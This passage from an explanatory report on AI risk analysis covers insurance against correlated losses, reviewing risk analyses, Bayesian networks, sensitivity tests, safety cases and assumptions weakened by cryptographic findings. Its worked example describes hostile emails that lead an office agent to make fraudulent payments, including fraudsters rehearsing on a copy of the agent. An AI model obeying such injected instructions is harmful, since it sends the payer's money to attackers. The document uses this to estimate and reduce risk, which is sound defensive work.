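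Insurers say that losses from AI could coincide. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who argues that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer but can't easily price a failure at an AI provider that hits many customers together. Hurricanes also affect many customers at once, but insurers have long records of them and an agreed scale of strength, and they have neither for faulty model updates.

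Suppose one insurer fully covers all 1,650 deployments of the office agent, each of which loses an average of $2,000 a year. If the failures are independent, a reserve of a few million dollars is enough for almost any year. If a tenth of each deployment's failure probability comes from a cause that hits all of them at once, the insurer needs $330 million to be sure of paying every claim. Investors who expect 8% a year on that money would want $26.4 million, or $16,000 per customer. Adding the average loss brings the annual premium to at least $18,000. The real surcharge would be lower, because an insurer can use the same reserve to back its storm and car policies, but many customers would still refuse to pay it.

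The insurer could instead cap its payout at $20 million per event. The cost of the reserve would fall to about $970 per customer, but after a shared failure each customer would receive only about six cents per dollar of loss, or nothing if the policy excluded such failures.

Insurers' commercial interest in fears about AI matters here too. Zurich's study raises public-private schemes as a possible answer to the largest losses, and Zurich would benefit from them because taxpayers would bear part of the cost. Asia Insurance Review quotes a report by Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, and Armilla, which sells AI insurance. According to the report, past losses become an unreliable guide for systemic AI risk, and insurers may need entirely new approaches. Both companies could earn money from those approaches. But an insurer that refuses to cover AI gives up premiums, so it has some reason not to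 exaggerate the risk.

Anyone can check the arithmetic of shared losses, but the probability of a shared failure is harder to check. When an insurer excludes AI from a policy, that is only weak evidence that such a failure is likely, because the insurer may exclude a risk it can't estimate. The exclusion does shift the damage to the policyholder. If a bad update costs a small building firm $200,000 and its policy excludes AI, the firm may have to close, which would also hurt its suppliers and the clients whose houses are half built.

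## Checking whether a finished analysis can be trusted

A clinic manager, an insurer or a regulator may have to accept or reject a risk analysis that someone else wrote. They rarely have the time or data to redo it, but they can make five checks. Doing them in order makes sense, because a careful estimate is little use if it covers the wrong system.

| Check | What to ask for | A reason to send the analysis back |
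|---|---|---|
| The scope matches real use | A random sample of recent tasks | Many tasks fall outside the scope statement |
| The assumptions are written down | A list with the evidence for each | An important number has no source |
| Independence is justified | Evidence wherever the analyst multiplied probabilities | Two safeguards share a model, a supplier or a person |
| Ranges are shown | Low and high values for the inputs and the total | The total is a single figure |
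| Someone independent has repeated the work | The second analyst's own estimates | The reviewer checked only the arithmetic |

### Scope and assumptions

People find new uses for a general-purpose system after the analyst has finished. To check the scope, a clinic manager could compare 200 random tasks from last month's logs with the office agent's scope statement. If ten of them are orders for medicines, which the statement doesn't mention, about 5% of the agent's work is outside the analysis (probably between 2% and 9%, given the sample size). The analyst then has to add the orders to the analysis, or the provider has to block them.

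Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the assumptions behind each number, the evidence, and the analyst's confidence. Part of such a record for the office agent might look like this, again with invented numbers.

| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile email succeeds 0.5% of the time | Last year's logs | Low | All estimates of email fraud |
| The software check misses at most one misread amount in 100 | It caught all of 300 real misreads | High | The number of wrong payments |
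| Nobody can forge the provider's signature on an update | Cryptographers have tried for decades to break such signatures | High | The safety of all 1,650 deployments |

Analysts easily leave out assumptions like the last one because nearly everyone relies on them. A reader can look for such gaps by asking what would have to be true for the three largest risks in the analysis to stay as small as estimated.

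### Independence and Bayesian networks

Checking whether parameters are independent gets harder as a risk model grows. Jackson and colleagues point out that going from five parameters to ten raises the number of pairs that could be correlated from ten to 45. Most current models of AI risk assume that the parameters are independent, usually without good reason. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Analysts can model such links explicitly, but each link adds a number to estimate, and the uncertainty in that number can cancel out the benefit. These problems are a strong argument for keeping risk models small.

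The workshop of 22 experts behind the paper considered two approaches. One is the scenario model described earlier, which follows an attack step by step and estimates the yearly loss. The other, proposed in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), uses Bayesian networks to judge whether a risk has crossed a set limit.

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of uncertain events and conditions, called nodes. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probability of the second. A table for each node gives its probability for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

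Suppose some fraudsters have practised on their own copy of the office agent. Their emails are more likely to fool the agent, and their invoices are more likely to fool the clerk. The network has an arrow from "practised fraudster" to each of those two events.

| Sender | Share of hostile emails | Agent obeys | Clerk approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised fraudster | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Anyone else | 90% | 1% | 10% |

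An analyst who tested the agent and the clerk separately on a random sample of these emails would find that the agent obeys 2.9% of them and the clerk approves 14%. Multiplying the two gives a success rate of 0.4%. The network instead calculates the rate for each kind of sender and then combines them:

$$0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 \approx 1.1\%$$

The true rate is almost three times the first estimate because emails that fool the agent also tend to fool the clerk.

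Analysts can also use a network to infer likely causes from evidence. If a fraud succeeds, the probability that a practised fraudster sent the email rises from 10% to 92%. The next email from the same sender then has about a 9% chance of success, so the firm should block the sender first.

A scenario model is better at showing which step of an attack to block and what that would save, while a Bayesian network is better at representing shared causes and taking in new evidence. But a standard network can't contain loops, such as attackers responding to a defence and defenders responding in turn. Its tables also grow quickly, so a node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows. Touzet and colleagues add that the arrows are a strong assumption that is hard to check. An analyst who never thought of practised fraudsters would leave that node out and get 0.4% again.

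The difference between the two approaches is partly a matter of habit, since a scenario model can also use probabilities that depend on the kind of attacker. Jackson and colleagues don't choose one over the other, and report an emerging consensus that the field will need several kinds of model for different decisions.

### Ranges and a sensitivity test

A range can describe how much losses vary from year to year, which they do even if every assumption is correct, or how far off the estimated average may be because the assumptions are wrong. The ranges that Murray and colleagues collect from experts describe only the second kind of uncertainty. Touzet and colleagues cite a scale by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell that ranks analyses showing both kinds as the most informative. In these analyses, the analyst draws a curve of how likely losses of each size are, then draws further curves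 for other plausible assumptions. If the curves lie far apart, the analyst knows little about the risk.

A *sensitivity test* shows which assumptions matter most. The analyst changes one input at a time, then several together, and recalculates the result. The expected yearly loss from attacks on the office agent was $18.5 million, assuming that 0.5% of hostile emails succeed and that σ, the spread of the losses, is 2. The last column shows the expected yearly loss if a payment limit caps each loss at $100,000.

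| Success per email | σ | Expected yearly loss | With the payment limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 | $18.5 million | $6.8 million |
| 5% | 2 | $185 million | $68 million |
| 0.5% | 2.5 | $57 million | $7.7 million |
| 5% | 2.5 | $570 million | $77 million |

Raising the success rate multiplies the loss by ten, and widening the spread multiplies it by about three. Together they multiply it by about 31. Adding the two separate increases would have given about $223 million, so analysts should also change inputs together.

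It makes sense to measure the success rate next, because it has the larger effect and a rough test needs only 200 new test emails. These should produce about one success if the rate is 0.5% and about ten if it is 5%. The testers would need to be as skilled as real fraudsters, or the measured rate will be too low.

The ranking of the inputs depends on how far the analyst varies each one. A 10% increase in the success rate adds 10% to the loss, while a 10% increase in σ adds 52%. The analyst should therefore vary each input across its own plausible range, which may be wider than it looks. If the estimate of σ comes from only 20 past frauds, the true value could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.9. With the median loss still at $10,000, the expected total would then be between $8 million and $180 million. Records of 200 frauds would narrow this to between about $13 million and $29 million, so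 collecting them is nearly as urgent as testing the emails.

With the payment limit in place (last column), widening the spread adds less than $1 million to the base estimate, so the provider no longer needs to know σ precisely. The limit also saves at least $11.7 million in every row. If it costs $2 million a year in delayed payments, the provider could instead introduce it now and measure the success rate afterwards.

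### Repeating the work

A reviewer who sees the first analyst's numbers tends to stay close to them. A better check is to have a second analyst repeat the analysis from the scope statement and the raw data, and to compare results only when both have finished. If their totals differ by a factor of 50, the two can go through their assumptions to find the cause. Few analyses of AI risk are repeated this way. For the nine cyberattack models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, one expert reviewed each baseline, which is useful but a much weaker check than repeating the analysis.

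Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe agreed that, to keep audits independent, an organisation shouldn't sell services to an AI developer and then audit it. Some wanted developers to produce at least a basic risk model, which outsiders could then challenge with their own information. Outsiders need access to do this, but a detailed model of an attack could also help attackers. The participants therefore proposed sharing general findings widely and giving the details only to trusted technical bodies. They also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose a risk before fixing it, since companies may otherwise keep quiet.

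Two careful analysts can agree and still be wrong, so the best test of an analysis is to compare its predictions with what happened, which is called *back-testing*. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes that most concern AI researchers have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. For lesser incidents, sources often disagree about the damage. Jackson and colleagues expect it to become harder to measure how much AI adds to cyberattacks, because few attackers will still work without it.

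They suggest two partial substitutes. The first is to check whether a risk model is stable. If the same few factors matter most even when different experts supply the inputs, the model is at least consistent, although it could be consistently wrong. The second is to test one part of the risk model with an experiment. Researchers can give an AI model to some novice hackers but not others, then compare the difference in their success with the difference the risk model predicted.

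The office agent is easier to check because its small failures are common. Suppose the analyst gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities, such as the number of double payments next quarter. About 18 of the results should fall within their ranges. If only 12 do, the ranges are too narrow, and the analyst should widen them and the other ranges in the analysis. But even if 18 did, that would not validate the estimate for the bad update that costs $330 million, because no such event would have been among the 20.

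When back-testing is impossible, comparing several models can help. Two models might give yearly loss estimates of $10 million and $100 million but both predict that a payment limit would save more than a better email filter. According to Jackson and colleagues, this kind of agreement may matter more for a decision than an accurate total. It is only reassuring if the models rest on different evidence, because two models that both use last year's logs will share any errors in them.

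Instead of a risk analysis, a developer may offer a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Touzet and colleagues say that a safety case can't replace a risk analysis, because its writer looks for enough evidence to support a conclusion and doesn't try to list every way the system could cause harm. They cite Nancy Leveson's warning that people who write safety cases tend to overlook contrary evidence. Leveson recommends that they try to show that the system is *unsafe*. A reader can ask for the results of such an attempt, and should be suspicious if nobody has made one.

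### The dispute over numbers

Touzet and colleagues think that analysts should put numbers on these risks, though some experts doubt that they should. Numbers make it easier to compare scenarios and to see which step of an attack adds most to the risk. To produce them, analysts must also state their assumptions, which others can correct. The nuclear industry's experience gives some support to this view. The accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979 involved a chain of equipment failures and human errors. Analysts had struggled to predict such chains by checking against a fixed set of accidents, but the newer probabilistic methods were well suited to them.

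Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, take the opposite view of systems built on language models. They argue that probabilistic analysis works when people know what could go wrong and mainly need to estimate how likely it is. With language models, nobody can list all the possible outcomes, and attackers keep adding to them, so a numerical estimate can look more precise than the evidence allows. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem and warn that people tend to give too much weight to numbers, even those of doubtful accuracy.

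Whether an estimate is good enough depends on its use. In the sensitivity table, the payment limit cuts the expected loss by about 63% whether 250 or 2,500 attacks succeed, so the provider can compare defences without knowing the number of attacks. But an insurer deciding how much money to hold in reserve needs the total, and would make very different decisions for $18.5 million and $570 million. Showing that a risk is below a legal limit requires a cautious upper estimate.

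An analyst who calls a risk "moderate" instead of giving a number is still guessing, but readers can't tell what the estimate was. Ranked scores can also put risks in the wrong order, as the FMEA example showed. The objection to numbers is strongest for events with no track record, and Gutfraind and Bier themselves expect probabilities to become more useful as data accumulate. The office agent makes 2 million payments a year, so its provider can already estimate how often it pays twice. For the bad update, the cost is easier to estimate than the probability, and the analyst should say so instead of hiding the difference in an average.

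### Safeguards that don't depend on a probability

Gutfraind and Bier recommend borrowing from a catalogue of more than 100 strategies that engineers, doctors and others use when they can't calculate the odds. When a team reviewed the catalogue for a system that answered questions from a collection of documents, it judged 15% of the strategies to be both highly promising and new to the project, and it had already considered or used another 31%. This suggests the catalogue is a good source of ideas, but the figures don't show whether the ideas prevented any errors.

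A *safety margin* is one of the oldest of these strategies. Engineers design lifts to carry more weight than they expect, which also protects people if the engineers have made a mistake. Similarly, a building firm that could survive losing $50,000 might let the office agent pay out only $10,000 a day, which would give the firm five days to notice a fraud. However, a lift engineer knows roughly how much passengers weigh, while the firm has no comparable evidence that someone will notice within five days, so its choice of margin still involves a guess about how likely that is.

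*Containment* limits how far a failure can spread, for example by letting the payment tool pay only accounts on record, or by trying an update on 80 customers first. A *fail-safe* design goes into a safe state when something looks wrong. For instance, the agent could stop and call a clerk if a supplier's bank details have changed. These measures work against attacks nobody has predicted, but clerks have to handle every genuine change of account, and after 50 false alarms they may stop looking closely.

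An organisation can prohibit the worst outcomes outright and use probabilities for everything else. Touzet and colleagues found some mixture of these two approaches in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. An aircraft must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff, however unlikely that is. Regulators also require banks to show that they could survive a specified recession.

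The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, doesn't accept probabilistic estimates for certification because nobody can verify them. Its engineers must instead prove with measurements and tests that a hull stays watertight. Submarine engineers have still used probabilistic estimates to study fires in new lithium-ion batteries, with which they had little experience.

The method is harder to apply to AI because nobody can yet prove that a large neural network will never do a particular thing. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems with provable safety properties. For now, ordinary software around the network can enforce some prohibitions. The office agent's payment tool can block a second payment for the same invoice number, whatever the model writes. No such rule can guarantee that the agent never records a wrong dose, because the software would need the correct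 dose for comparison. The analyst still has to estimate how often the agent makes that error. The enforced rules also need testing, since Knight Capital had a counter that was supposed to stop its orders and it failed.

### When an analysis expires

A correct analysis can become out of date. The scope statement for the office agent lists events that call for a review, such as a new model version or a new tool. Participants in the workshop generally favoured triggers of this kind, and Jackson and colleagues suggest several more, including a new kind of attack, new test results, and the failure of a central assumption. Some of these changes happen outside the provider's company, such as a bank no longer checking account names, so the provider needs someone to watch for them.

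Almost every computer system depends on the assumption that its cryptography is secure, and in December 2026 that assumption came into question. On December 2, the NSA, which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies and the government agree that there is no immediate threat to the public at large. The companies have not published their methods, and their statement doesn't identify the affected algorithms.

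The office agent relies on cryptography when it connects to a bank, when staff log in, and when a customer's computer checks that an update comes from the provider. None of this changed in December. As Anthropic and OpenAI point out, the weaknesses in the underlying mathematics have always existed. The analyst had high confidence that nobody could forge the provider's signature because people had tried for decades and failed. Since December, that record has been a weaker argument.

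The analyst can't tell whether the assumption is false, but should lower the confidence rating and find out which algorithms the agent uses. The assumption matters more than most entries because an attacker who could forge the signature might send a malicious update to all 1,650 deployments at once. If the threat isn't immediate, the estimate for the coming year may barely change. An estimate for the next ten years could change much more, since someone could copy encrypted patient records today and read them once an attack becomes practical.

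The companies' response shows how quickly a plan can become outdated. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several more years to move to *post-quantum* cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers and doesn't have the newly found weaknesses. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. An executive order earlier in the year had already moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

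Otto also reports that the NSA told organisations to list where they use public-key cryptography, and stressed that being able to replace an algorithm matters as much as its strength. For any shared assumption, an analyst can likewise record how long it would take to replace whatever relies on it. If the provider can change its signatures in a week, it can respond to a new weakness with an urgent repair, but if the change takes three years, it has to start before anyone knows whether an attack will work.

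In the same week, Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematical case for two of the new standards, although it found no practical way to break either. The analyst should therefore keep the assumption on the list even after the switch to the new standards, with the new algorithm's name and new evidence beside it.
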